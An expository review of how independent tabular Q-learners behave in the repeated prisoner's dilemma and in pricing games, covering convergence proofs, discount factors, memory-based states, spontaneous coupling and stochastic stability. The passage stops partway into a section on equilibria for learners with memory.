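# Tabular Q-learning in repeated games: when independent learners reach Nash equilibrium, and how the discount factor and the choice of states matter

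## Q-learning, repeated games and the meaning of convergence

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method for learning which action to take in each situation. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, and it updates one entry after every step. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge for a single decision-maker in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In that setting, there is a proof that the estimates converge to the correct values.

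The proof does not cover two learners who share an environment. Economists care about this case because sellers increasingly let software set prices, so one seller's program adjusts to prices that another program is also adjusting. One benchmark for the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Independent learners keep separate tables and treat each other as part of the environment. They sometimes reach a Nash equilibrium, but they can also cycle or settle into cooperation that no equilibrium supports. The outcome depends heavily on how much weight the learners put on future payoffs and what they record about past play.

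### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Most of the precise results concern the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A player who defects alone gets T, mutual cooperation pays each player R, mutual defection pays each P, and a lone cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with human players using T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and three values of R. A player's own payoffs in their game are:

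| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 32, 40 or 48 | S = 12 |
| Defect | T = 50 | P = 25 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which is also better for them than taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns averages (50 + 12)/2 = 31 per round, just under the lowest R.

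In the repeated game, the same two players play every round, and each values a stream of payoffs by its discounted sum. A payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 40 in every round is worth 400 and a payoff of 25 in every round is worth 250. A strategy is a rule that maps the history of play to an action. Some Nash equilibria of the repeated game depend on threats that a player would be better off not carrying out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes these by requiring a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Such an equilibrium is strict if every deviation lowers the deviator's discounted sum.

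By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can support almost any feasible pair of payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold them to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the theorem in Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version. In the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria include permanent cooperation and many outcomes that favor one player, so we learn little from a report that two learners "reached an equilibrium" unless we know which one.

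### How states turn history into a table

After t rounds of the prisoner's dilemma there are 4^t possible histories, so no finite table can have a row for every history of a game that continues indefinitely. The designer of a Q-learner therefore chooses a coarser description of the situation, called the state, and the learner bases its action only on that. A common choice is memory-k, which records both players' actions in the last k rounds. With k = 1 there are four states, so the table has eight entries and can express 2^4 = 16 strategies. With k = 2 there are 16 states and 65,536 strategies. With k = 3 there are 64 states and about 18 billion billion strategies. This growth helps explain why most of the theory stops at k = 1.

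At the other extreme, a stateless learner has one state and two entries in its table. It cannot punish a defection because it cannot act differently after one. Garrido-Merchán points out that strategies that ignore history can support only equilibria of the single round, which in this game means mutual defection, but that remembering even one round is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium for patient players. The choice of states therefore partly determines which equilibria the learners can find.

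The next table lists the most common memory-one strategies. States give the learner's own action first, so CD means that the learner cooperated and the opponent defected. The same round is DC for the opponent. The last column shows how two copies of the strategy play after a round in which exactly one of them defected.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies, after a lone defection |
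|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | Return to CC at once |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | DD for good |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | Take turns defecting for good |
| Grim trigger (memory-one) | C | D | D | D | DD for good |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | One round of DD, then CC for good |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | D | D | D | C | Alternate between DD and CC |

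Win-stay, lose-shift is also called Pavlov. Grim trigger in this form is slightly more forgiving than the textbook version, which punishes forever. A memory-one learner has no record of older defections, so if both players cooperated in the same round by accident, they would go on cooperating.

### The update rule and exploration

Suppose the learner is in state s, takes action a, receives payoff r and finds itself in state s′. It then revises a single entry of its table, Q(s, a):

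new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ × max Q(s′, ·))

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the largest entry in the row for the new state. The last pair of parentheses contains the new evidence, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best continuation from s′ according to the current table. Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new evidence, where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1.

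In this example, R = 40, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9. Both players cooperated in the last round, so the state is CC. The entry for defecting after CC is 300, and the larger entry in the DC row is 280. The learner now defects while the opponent cooperates again, so the learner receives 50 and the state becomes DC. The new evidence is 50 + 0.9 × 280 = 302, and the updated entry for defecting after CC is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 302 = 300.3. Every other entry stays the same, including the one for cooperating after CC.

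The opponent updates its own table after the same round, in which it cooperated after CC and received 12. If its entry for that action was 390 and the larger entry in its CD row is 280, its new evidence is 12 + 252 = 264, and the entry falls to 371.1. The defection has barely changed the first learner's table, but it has lowered the opponent's estimate of the value of cooperating after CC by almost 19 points. If that estimate falls below the opponent's entry for defecting after CC, the opponent will start defecting in that state, which changes the environment the first learner faces.

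Most of these learners choose actions by the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the greedy action, the one with the highest entry in the current row, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so a learner with two actions departs from its greedy strategy with probability ε/2. Kasberger and colleagues let ε shrink exponentially, and in their baseline it is about 0.1 after 100,000 rounds and about 0.0001 after 400,000. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep ε constant because, they argue, software in a changing market would have to keep exploring. The two schedules lead to different kinds of long-run behaviour, so results from one do not automatically carry over to the other.

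### Why the single-agent guarantee fails

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values, the true discounted payoffs from each action in each state when the learner acts optimally afterwards. Their theorem needs the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner stores a separate value for each pair.
- The average payoff and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the learner's action.
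- Payoffs are bounded.
- For every pair, the learning rates over successive visits add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite. (A rate of 1/n on the nth visit will do. Rates that shrink faster can leave early errors in place, and rates that do not shrink let random noise in forever.)
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The proof treats the learner's experience as a deck of cards. Each card records the state, action, payoff, next state and learning rate at one step. Watkins and Dayan define an artificial decision problem on the deck. To take an action, one searches down from the top for a card with the right state and action, accepts it with probability equal to its learning rate, collects its payoff, moves to its next state and continues with the cards underneath. They show that the entries of the Q-table are exactly the optimal values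 of this artificial problem. As the deck grows, its average payoffs and transition frequencies approach those of the real environment, so the table approaches the real optimal values.

When the opponent is also learning, the condition on payoffs and next states fails. A learner that defects after CC receives a payoff of 50 or 25 depending on the opponent's action, which also affects the next state. The payoff and next state therefore depend on the opponent's Q-table as well as the learner's own state and action, and that table changes as the opponent learns.

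Nothing goes wrong as long as the opponent stands still. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an opponent who always plays tit-for-tat. The only thing worth tracking is then the learner's own last action, because the opponent is about to copy it, and the game reduces to an ordinary two-state decision problem that standard methods solve exactly. The trouble is that each fixed opponent gives a different problem with a different solution. The optimal values after CC, for R = 40, δ = 0.9 and an opponent who never explores, work out as follows:

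| Opponent's fixed strategy | Value of cooperating after CC | Value of defecting after CC |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 490 | 500 |
| Always defect | 237 | 250 |
| Tit-for-tat | 400 | 384.8 |
| Grim trigger | 400 | 275 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 400 | 396.5 |

The entry of 300 in the worked example is too high if the opponent plays grim trigger and almost 100 points too low if it plays win-stay, lose-shift. The better action also changes from row to row. In terms of the proof, the deck fills up with cards that record play against an opponent who has since changed strategy, and adding more of these cards does not help. One way around this is for the players to take turns learning. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) analyses players who each learn an optimal strategy against a fixed opponent, then keep that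 strategy fixed while the opponent learns. This restores the theorem's condition within each turn but does not guarantee that the turns ever end.

Simulations often violate other convergence conditions too. A constant learning rate such as 0.15 violates the requirement that the squared learning rates have a finite sum. An exponentially shrinking ε produces only finitely many random actions in expectation (about 43,000 per learner in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline), so some entries in the Q-table may permanently stop being updated. Different schedules for the learning rate and ε could fix both problems, but they would not remove the nonstationarity caused by an opponent who is also learning.

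Learners may still converge when a sufficient condition for convergence fails. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that learners converge if they start close enough to a strict equilibrium, even though the environment is not stationary. But rules this simple cannot be expected to converge in every game from every starting point. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no smooth adjustment rule without memory or randomness converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if no player uses the others' payoffs. The theorem does not extend to all rules with memory and randomness, since they later showed that rules with two rounds of recall and some randomisation converge in games that have a pure-strategy equilibrium.

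Minimax-Q and Nash-Q store a value for each combination of all players' actions, and they need more information than independent Q-learning. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that minimax-Q replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the payoff a player can guarantee against a hostile opponent, which suits zero-sum games and requires observing the opponent's actions. Nash-Q instead uses a Nash equilibrium payoff of the game defined by the current tables, so each learner must also observe everyone else's payoffs. Its convergence proof covers only a narrow class of games. The independent Q-learners considered here need only their own payoffs and the state.

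### The discount factor does two jobs

In game theory δ measures patience, and patience determines whether cooperation is worth protecting. With R = 40, defecting on a cooperator gains 10 points immediately. If the response is mutual defection, it costs 15 points in every later round. When the punishment lasts forever, those future losses are worth 15 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which comes to 15 at δ = 0.5 and 135 at δ = 0.9. (For grim trigger the balance tips at δ = 0.4. Other strategies have other thresholds.)

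The discount factor δ also determines how much the update relies on the learner's own estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply payoffs by 1 − δ to keep the table on the scale of a single round. Each entry then moves toward (1 − δ) × r + δ × max Q(s′, ·), a weighted average of the payoff just received and an estimate already in the table. At δ = 0.5 the two have equal weight, while at δ = 0.95 the payoff has 5% of the weight and the estimate has 95%. With a learning rate of 0.15, a single payoff therefore enters the update with weight 0.075 at δ = 0.5 and 0.0075 at δ = 0.95.

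So a patient learner is slow to learn from what happened and is more affected by errors elsewhere in its table. In the worked example, an error of 11 points in the DC row would shift the evidence for defecting by about 10 points, which is the difference between T and R. Entries in rows like DC are also the most likely to be wrong, because learners who have settled into cooperation rarely visit them.

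In Kasberger and colleagues' main simulations, δ appears in the update rule and in the starting entries of the table, which the researchers set at 6/(1 − δ) plus a random number between 0 and 1. It does not affect how long a match lasts. Two learners play one unbroken match, and the researchers measure how often they cooperate over 1,000 rounds at the end, without discounting. In the human experiments, δ was instead the probability that a match continued for another round. The two uses of δ are equivalent for a risk-neutral player who calculates optimally, but they need not be for a learner, because changing δ changes the learning process as well as the incentives.

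This complicates one of Garrido-Merchán's conclusions. In an example with an equilibrium threshold of 1/2, he argues that an experimenter who finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has measured the threshold and not a property of the learning algorithm. His warning against crediting an algorithm with what the incentives explain is fair. But changing δ also changes the weights in the learning update, so we can't tell from this experiment alone how much of the change in behavior came from incentives. Varying R while holding δ fixed is a cleaner test, because it changes the incentive to cooperate without changing those weights.

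### Four things that researchers call convergence

In the strictest sense, Q-values converge when every entry in both learners' tables approaches a limit. Watkins and Dayan proved this kind of convergence for one learner. If each of two learners' tables converges to the optimal values against the other's final strategy, then each strategy is a best reply to the other in every state, and the pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

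Greedy strategies can settle well before the Q-table entries do, because a strategy depends only on which entry in each row is larger. Kasberger and colleagues stop training when neither learner has changed its greedy action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. This rule is sensible for a simulation, but it does not establish that the entries have stopped changing or are accurate.

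Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a table can converge to one that supports an equilibrium without the payoffs earned during learning converging to that equilibrium's payoffs. Continued exploration can make the difference very large. Suppose two players' greedy strategies are fixed at grim trigger and ε is constant at 0.1, so that each departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds. From CC, at least one of them defects with probability 0.0975. They return to CC only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has probability 0.0025. In the long run they both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds, although without exploration they would keep cooperating from CC. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift would also keep cooperating from CC without exploration, but with the same ε they both cooperate in about 82% of rounds, because they recover from a lone defection within two rounds.

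When exploration and the learning rate both stay constant, the strategies may never settle, because an unlucky run of rounds can always reverse the order of two entries in a learner's Q-table. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore study occupation times, the fractions of rounds that the learners spend in each of the 256 possible pairs of memory-one strategies. Convergence in this sense means that these fractions approach fixed values even though play keeps moving between pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that this happens when the learning rate is small enough, but they prove only a weaker result, that all pairs made up of best replies belong to a single set within which play can always get from any pair to any other.

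A settled pair of greedy strategies need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, two learners who both use win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, each earns 48 and 25 in turn, an average of 36.5 per round. A player who switched to defecting in every round would still face a cooperating opponent every other round and earn 50 and 25 in turn, an average of 37.5. The switch raises the player's payoff at any discount factor and any R below 50. Yet in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline simulations at R = 48, 56% of the learners ended training with win-shift, lose-shift at δ = 0.9, and 64% at δ = 0.95.

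The update rule shows how such a mistake can last. To find the better strategy, the learner needs an accurate entry for defecting after DD, and that entry depends on the highest entry in the DC row. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the values in the DC row are often too low because they reflect an earlier stretch of training in which both players were simply defecting. Once exploration has faded, the learner almost never enters DC again, so these values stay too low.

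## Learners without memory: convergence, cycles and cooperation that is not an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, a stateless learner's table has one row with two entries, Q(C) and Q(D). Both actions lead back to the only state, so the continuation term in the update, δ × max Q, is the same whichever action the learner took. Against a fixed opponent, the gap between the two actions' optimal values therefore equals the gap between their immediate payoffs. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with R = 40, defecting is worth 10 points more than cooperating when the opponent cooperates and 13 points more when the opponent defects. These gaps are the same at δ = 0 and δ = 0.99, so a higher discount factor gives a stateless learner no reason to cooperate.

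The discount factor changes how fast the estimates move. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, split the update into two parts. One moves the entry toward r/(1 − δ), the value of receiving the same payoff forever, at rate α(1 − δ). The other moves it toward the largest entry in the row at rate αδ, and is zero for the greedy action, whose entry is already the largest. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, a learner that keeps choosing its greedy action moves that action's entry only 1.5% of the way toward r/(1 − δ) each round. When it explores another action, that action's entry also moves 13.5% of the way toward the largest entry, almost regardless of its payoff.

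This side effect disappears if the learner updates both Q-values every round, using the payoff that the other action would have earned. δ then cancels from the gap Q(D) − Q(C), and the new gap is (1 − α) times the old gap plus α times the payoff difference. That difference is always 10 or 13, so wherever the gap starts, it ends up between 10 and 13, and the learner defects. The cooperation described below arises only because standard Q-learners update just the Q-value of the action they took.

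### Convergence under smoothed choice

The cleanest convergence proofs assume softmax choice (also called logit or Boltzmann choice) instead of ε-greedy choice. A softmax learner picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ means more randomness. Its choice probabilities change gradually as the Q-values change, whereas an ε-greedy learner abruptly switches which action it favours when one Q-value overtakes the other.

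Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, show that learners who choose actions based on estimated values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium. The problem arises with mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. A player will randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff, so a learner with accurate estimates has equal Q-values for those actions. Softmax gives actions with equal Q-values equal probabilities, so the learner cannot play an equilibrium that requires choosing one action twice as often as another.

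Softmax learners can instead reach what Leslie and Collins call a Nash distribution, a perturbed equilibrium in which each player's action probabilities are the softmax response to the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40, both players defect about 93% of the time at a temperature of 5 and almost always at a temperature of 1.

Leslie and Collins prove that play converges to a Nash distribution with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff. Their learning rates shrink over time, much as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, and their algorithm enlarges the update for an action in proportion to how rarely the learner chooses it. They also let the two players' learning rates shrink at different speeds, so that the faster learner faces an opponent whose strategy is nearly constant. This version converges in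 some games where the basic one does not. *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) presents an earlier algorithm that runs two processes at different speeds and converges in partnership games with any number of players.

The prisoner's dilemma is neither a zero-sum game nor a partnership game, so these theorems do not cover it. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information* gives conditions for convergence to a perturbed equilibrium in any finite game, but its learners also receive accurate information about the payoffs of actions they did not choose. In *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, Chapman, Leslie and colleagues (2013) designed new forms of ε-greedy exploration to obtain convergence to Nash equilibrium when players must estimate payoffs from noisy observations. The standard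 ε-greedy rule has no comparable guarantee.

### Why ε-greedy learners chase each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 shows its greedy side in 95% of rounds, so it is predictable at any moment. An opponent who learns this will switch sides to exploit it. The first player then has a reason to switch too, and the pair cycle through the four combinations of greedy actions.

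Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analysed such learners in the limit of an infinitely small learning rate, where the randomness of exploration averages out. In matching pennies, they find that each loop slightly narrows the gap between the greedy and non-greedy Q-values, by a factor that depends on ε. The Q-values eventually converge to a tie, but the players approximate the mixed equilibrium only by switching their greedy actions forever, dividing their time between the actions in the equilibrium proportions.

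In other games even the proportions fail to settle. Wunder and colleagues give the example of a parent and a spoiled child, with the parent's payoff first:

| | Child behaves | Child misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parent spoils | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Parent punishes | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the parent spoils half the time and the child behaves two-thirds of the time, so the parent earns 2/3 on average and the child 1.5. Both earn more when the parent spoils and the child behaves, with 1 for the parent and 2 for the child. While these are the greedy actions, both learners' estimates climb above the equilibrium values. But a spoiled child prefers to misbehave, the parent then prefers to punish, the estimates fall, and the cycle starts again. Wunder and colleagues argue that ε-greedy learners never converge in games like this.

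If some player has a dominant action and no outcome gives both players more than the equilibrium does, these learners go to the equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma does have an outcome that is better for both players, mutual cooperation. Wunder and colleagues found that from some starting tables the learners never settle on defection in this game, and instead move irregularly between the actions while earning more on average than the equilibrium payoff. This is surprising because defecting is better whatever the other player does, so neither player needs to predict the other's action.

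### How two learners' estimates become coupled

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute this behaviour to a link that forms between the two tables, which they call spontaneous coupling. The explanation is easiest to follow in a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the opponent's by b, with b > c. For b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

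Suppose Alice and Bob have been cooperating, and each has Q(C) = 1 and Q(D) = 0.97. We set δ = 0 and α = 0.05 to keep the arithmetic short. In round 1 Alice explores by defecting, and after that both play their greedy actions. The table shows their Q-values after each round.

| Round | Alice plays | Bob plays | Alice's Q(C), Q(D) | Bob's Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000, 0.970 | 1.000, 0.970 |
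| 1 | D (exploring) | C | 1.000, 1.022 | 0.900, 0.970 |
| 2 | D | D | 1.000, 0.970 | 0.900, 0.922 |
| 3 | C | D | 0.900, 0.970 | 0.900, 0.975 |
| 4 | D | D | 0.900, 0.922 | 0.900, 0.927 |
| 5 | D | D | 0.900, 0.876 | 0.900, 0.880 |
| 6 | C | C | 0.905, 0.876 | 0.905, 0.880 |

Alice's experiment earns her 2, which raises her estimate for defecting above her estimate for cooperating. Bob's loss is large enough that he prefers to defect as well. Once both defect, each receives 0 and Q(D) drops by 5% a round, while Q(C) does not change because neither is cooperating. Alice returns to cooperation too early, in round 3, and takes a loss. After round 5, cooperation again has the higher estimate in both tables, and they return to it together.

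The players return to cooperation because of an estimation error, not because either has punished the other, since neither can remember earlier moves. While both defect, each player's estimate of the value of cooperating, Q(C), stays close to what it earned when the opponent was cooperating too. For defection to last, Q(C) would have to fall below 0, the value of mutual defection. Only cooperating against a defector pushes it down that far, and from a value of 1 this would take 14 such rounds with no mutual cooperation in between. The learners rarely play that many, because they tend to switch at nearly the same time.

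Banchio and Mantegazza simulated a version of the game in which each player can put two dollars into a pool that is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. Over 100,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the learners settled on defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with brief and irregular spells of defection. The Q-tables started with values higher than any the game could yield, a common way to make learners try every action early on.

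To find out when this happens, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with differential equations, an approximation that becomes exact as α goes to zero. If both players start with the same table, the cycles shrink to a single point at which Q(C) = Q(D) and each player divides its time between the two actions. They prove that this point exists when ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this bound is 2/3, far above the exploration rates of 0.1 or less that are usual in this literature. If the players start with different tables, the equations behave chaotically, but in simulations the path stays around a similar point.

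Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the corresponding result for the donation game. Alongside mutual defection there is a second attracting point, which they call a pseudo-equilibrium, whenever

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

(Banchio and Mantegazza's game has the same payoff differences as a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, so the two limits agree.) Geng and colleagues also give the fraction of time for which cooperation is the greedy action:

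w = 1/2 + √[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)] / (2(1 − ε))

For b = 2 and c = 1, the exploration limit is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. The last column below accounts for the learners' random actions as well as their greedy ones.

| ε | Time with cooperation greedy | Rounds in which a player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| 0.2 | 83.1% | 76.5% |
| 0.29 | 56.4% | 54.5% |
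| 0.3 | No pseudo-equilibrium | 15% (exploration only) |

At the exploration limit, cooperation is still the greedy action half the time, but just above it the pseudo-equilibrium abruptly disappears and only mutual defection remains. Below the limit, the initial Q-table determines whether the learners reach the pseudo-equilibrium or mutual defection, and sufficiently optimistic tables lead to cooperation. The discount factor appears in neither formula.

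### What lasts when exploration is rare

The differential equations describe learners with tiny learning rates. Two other papers keep the learning rate fixed and study where the learners spend their time in the very long run as exploration becomes rare. A pair of tables is stochastically stable if the share of time the learners spend there does not shrink to zero as exploration goes to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021 working paper; journal version 2024) applies this test to stateless learners with δ = 0. Without exploration, the learners can get stuck in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection is stochastically stable. A chain of single experiments, each with probability of order ε, is enough to lead the players out of cooperation. Once both have accurate estimates of the payoffs against a defector,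 they leave defection only if both experiment in the same round, which has probability of order ε². As ε shrinks, these simultaneous experiments become negligibly rare compared with single ones.

With softmax exploration the answer depends on the payoffs. A softmax learner rarely tries an action whose entry is far below the best one, so a low estimate for defecting protects cooperation. Dolgopolov shows that for two identical learners cooperation is stochastically stable, and defection is not, if

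2 × [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + … + (P − q_z)] < R − P

Here q₁ = S is the estimate for cooperating at the start of an escape from defection, and each later q is the estimate after one more round of joint cooperation, q_l = R − (1 − α)^(l−1) × (R − S). It takes z joint experiments to raise this estimate to P. The left side of the inequality measures how improbable the escape from defection is, and the right side does the same for the escape from cooperation. If the inequality is reversed, only defection is stable.

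In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the right side, R − P, is 4. At α = 0.1, the escape takes three joint experiments and the left side is 3.1, so cooperation wins. At α = 0.05, it takes five and the left side is about 5.2, so defection wins. With the payoffs that Kasberger and colleagues used (P = 25, S = 12 and R up to 48), the first term on the left alone is 26, which exceeds R − P even for the highest R, so defection wins at every learning rate. The condition does not depend on T. In the usual repeated-game analysis, the threshold for deterring defection with permanent punishment depends on T, R and P, but not on S.

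Dolgopolov's softmax result is compatible with that of Leslie and Collins, whose softmax learners converge to a perturbed version of equilibrium, because the two results take different limits. Leslie and Collins let the learning rate go to zero while keeping some randomness in the choices, which averages out luck. In Dolgopolov's limit, the randomness goes to zero but the learning rate stays above zero, so rare lucky sequences determine the outcome.

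Xu and Zhao extend the ε-greedy result to any δ below 1 and to games with more than two actions. Their theorem covers two-player symmetric games whose actions can be ranked so that:

- matching on a higher action pays both players more, and even matching on the lowest action beats losing;
- a player whose action is higher than the opponent's loses and always gets the same low payoff;
- whenever the players match above the lowest action, some lower action is a profitable undercut;
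- a higher action by the opponent never hurts.

Every prisoner's dilemma qualifies, with defection as the lower action. So does price competition in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market, if the grid of prices is fine enough. In all these games, the only stochastically stable Q-tables are those in which both players choose the lowest action and correctly value every other action against an opponent who plays the lowest. This holds for any positive learning rate and any starting table.

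This theorem and the coupling result again take different limits, and Xu and Zhao used simulations to test which one describes actual learners better. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula fits well with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a high δ. With other parameters, it can get the direction of an effect wrong. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6, where the formula predicts an increase. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 also reduced cooperation substantially in that range, although the formula predicts no effect. At the lower exploration rate, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the simulations closer to the formula, but cooperation appeared only from about g = 1.8 upward.

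Xu and Zhao attribute the failures to symmetry. In the differential equations, if two players start with equal tables, their tables stay equal. Real learners experiment at different times, so their tables drift apart. Once the gap is large enough, they can fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

Learners can take extremely long to settle on the lowest price, and how long depends heavily on δ. In a pricing game with 100 prices and ε set to one in ten billion, Xu and Zhao counted the experiments needed before the learners were locked into the lowest price. The number grew faster than exponentially in δ. An experiment with a profitable undercut starts a round of price cutting, which reduces the learners' inflated estimates for low prices. An experiment with an unprofitable price reverses this, because the update adds δ × max Q, which raises that price's estimate back toward the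 highest in the row.

Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk toward equilibrium. A higher δ lengthens the walk, since estimates respond less to payoffs, and also makes backward steps more likely. The expected time to reach equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to the length of the walk if forward steps are more common than backward ones, and exponentially if backward steps are more common. Their fitted model predicted convergence times well for parameter values outside the data used to fit it. It also accounts for a pattern at high δ, where lowering the learning rate first increases the convergence time, then reduces it, then increases it again.

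So δ can prolong cooperation between stateless learners even though it gives them no incentive to cooperate.

### Updating the actions not taken

If cooperation rests on outdated estimates, refreshing them should end it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) tested this with two simulated sellers, each with a unit cost of 2 and a choice of 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. The cheaper seller serves the whole market. As Banchio and Mantegazza describe the experiment, the sellers always chose the price with the highest entry and gave no weight to the future. Under asynchronous updating, in which a seller revises only the price it charged, prices stayed well above the competitive level. Under synchronous updating, in which the seller revises every price using the profit it would have earned against the rival's actual price, they fell to the static equilibrium. (The grid allows two equilibria, at about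 2.03 and 2.13.)

Banchio and Mantegazza give a general reason. They prove, in the same small-step approximation, that a learner that revises all its actions at equal speed learns its dominant action whenever the game has an equilibrium in dominant actions, almost regardless of how the opponents learn. Pricing games usually lack dominant actions, but if all players learn this way with little exploration, they end up with actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated ones. Xu and Zhao prove that, with fixed learning rates, synchronous learners in their class of games reach the equilibrium from any starting table without exploration.

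Both results depend on the game. Xu and Zhao cite Decarolis and colleagues, who simulated second-price auctions with three unequal bidders and found that synchronous updating made bidding less competitive. That game has several equilibria, and these proofs don't determine which one the learners will find. Synchronous updating also needs more information. To work out what another price would have earned, a seller has to know its rival's price and how customers would have responded.

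### Poor learning, or a prediction about software in use

Geng and colleagues attribute the pseudo-equilibrium to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, and set it aside to look for settings in which cooperation is actually the better action. Their explanation of the mechanism is right. Each learner would earn more by defecting against its opponent's current behaviour, and either more exploration or better use of information would reveal this. When the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, a player loses by defecting, but this requires learners with memory.

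Even if cooperation is a learning mistake, it can be a good prediction when the software in question makes that mistake. Removing the pseudo-equilibrium requires exploring in 29% of rounds for b = 2 and c = 1 and 67% for g = 1.8, and each random price costs a seller money. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners cooperate even though they keep exploring at a constant 10%. This weakens the objection, from work that Meylahn and Schäfer cite, that cooperative pricing in simulations comes from exploration schedules that fade out.

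The long-run return to defection is not very reassuring either. Xu and Zhao ran their prisoner's dilemma simulations for a billion rounds at α = 0.05 and ε = 0.00001, which would take about 1,900 years for a seller that changed its price once a minute.

A firm that judges its software by long-run profit would prefer to keep the error. In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, two coupled learners earn about 0.89 per round each. If one firm corrects the error by switching to synchronous updating, its software learns to defect, and its rival's software follows. Both firms then earn nothing beyond the returns to occasional exploration. Dolgopolov reaches a similar conclusion for softmax learners, where a designer does best with the highest possible learning rate and about as much experimentation as the rival.

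The prediction is weaker where firms differ. Xu and Zhao discuss a simulation by Lambin in which an established seller has stopped exploring before a newcomer arrives and starts to experiment. Prices then converge to the static equilibrium, because the newcomer's undercutting lowers the established seller's estimates and nothing raises them again. In Xu and Zhao's own simulations, keeping just one of the two sellers from trying unprofitable prices was enough to bring convergence within a practical time. There is therefore most reason to take this kind of cooperation seriously when similar programs explore at the same time, update only the prices they charge and know little about demand. None of these papers examines whether pricing software in use fits that description.

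## Which strategies are equilibria for learners that remember the past

A learner that remembers the last round can respond to a defection, so its opponent may lose by defecting. Cooperation can then be a best reply, which it never is for stateless learners. This depends on the opponent's strategy, which also changes as the opponent learns. We can find the possible end points of learning by looking for strategies that are best replies to themselves. If both players use the same one and have accurate Q-tables, neither has a reason to change.

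### Testing a strategy against a copy of itself

Suppose the opponent's strategy is fixed. In each state s we then know the opponent's action b, so each of the learner's actions a leads to a definite payoff and a definite next state s′. The correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(a, b) + δ × max Q(s′, ·)

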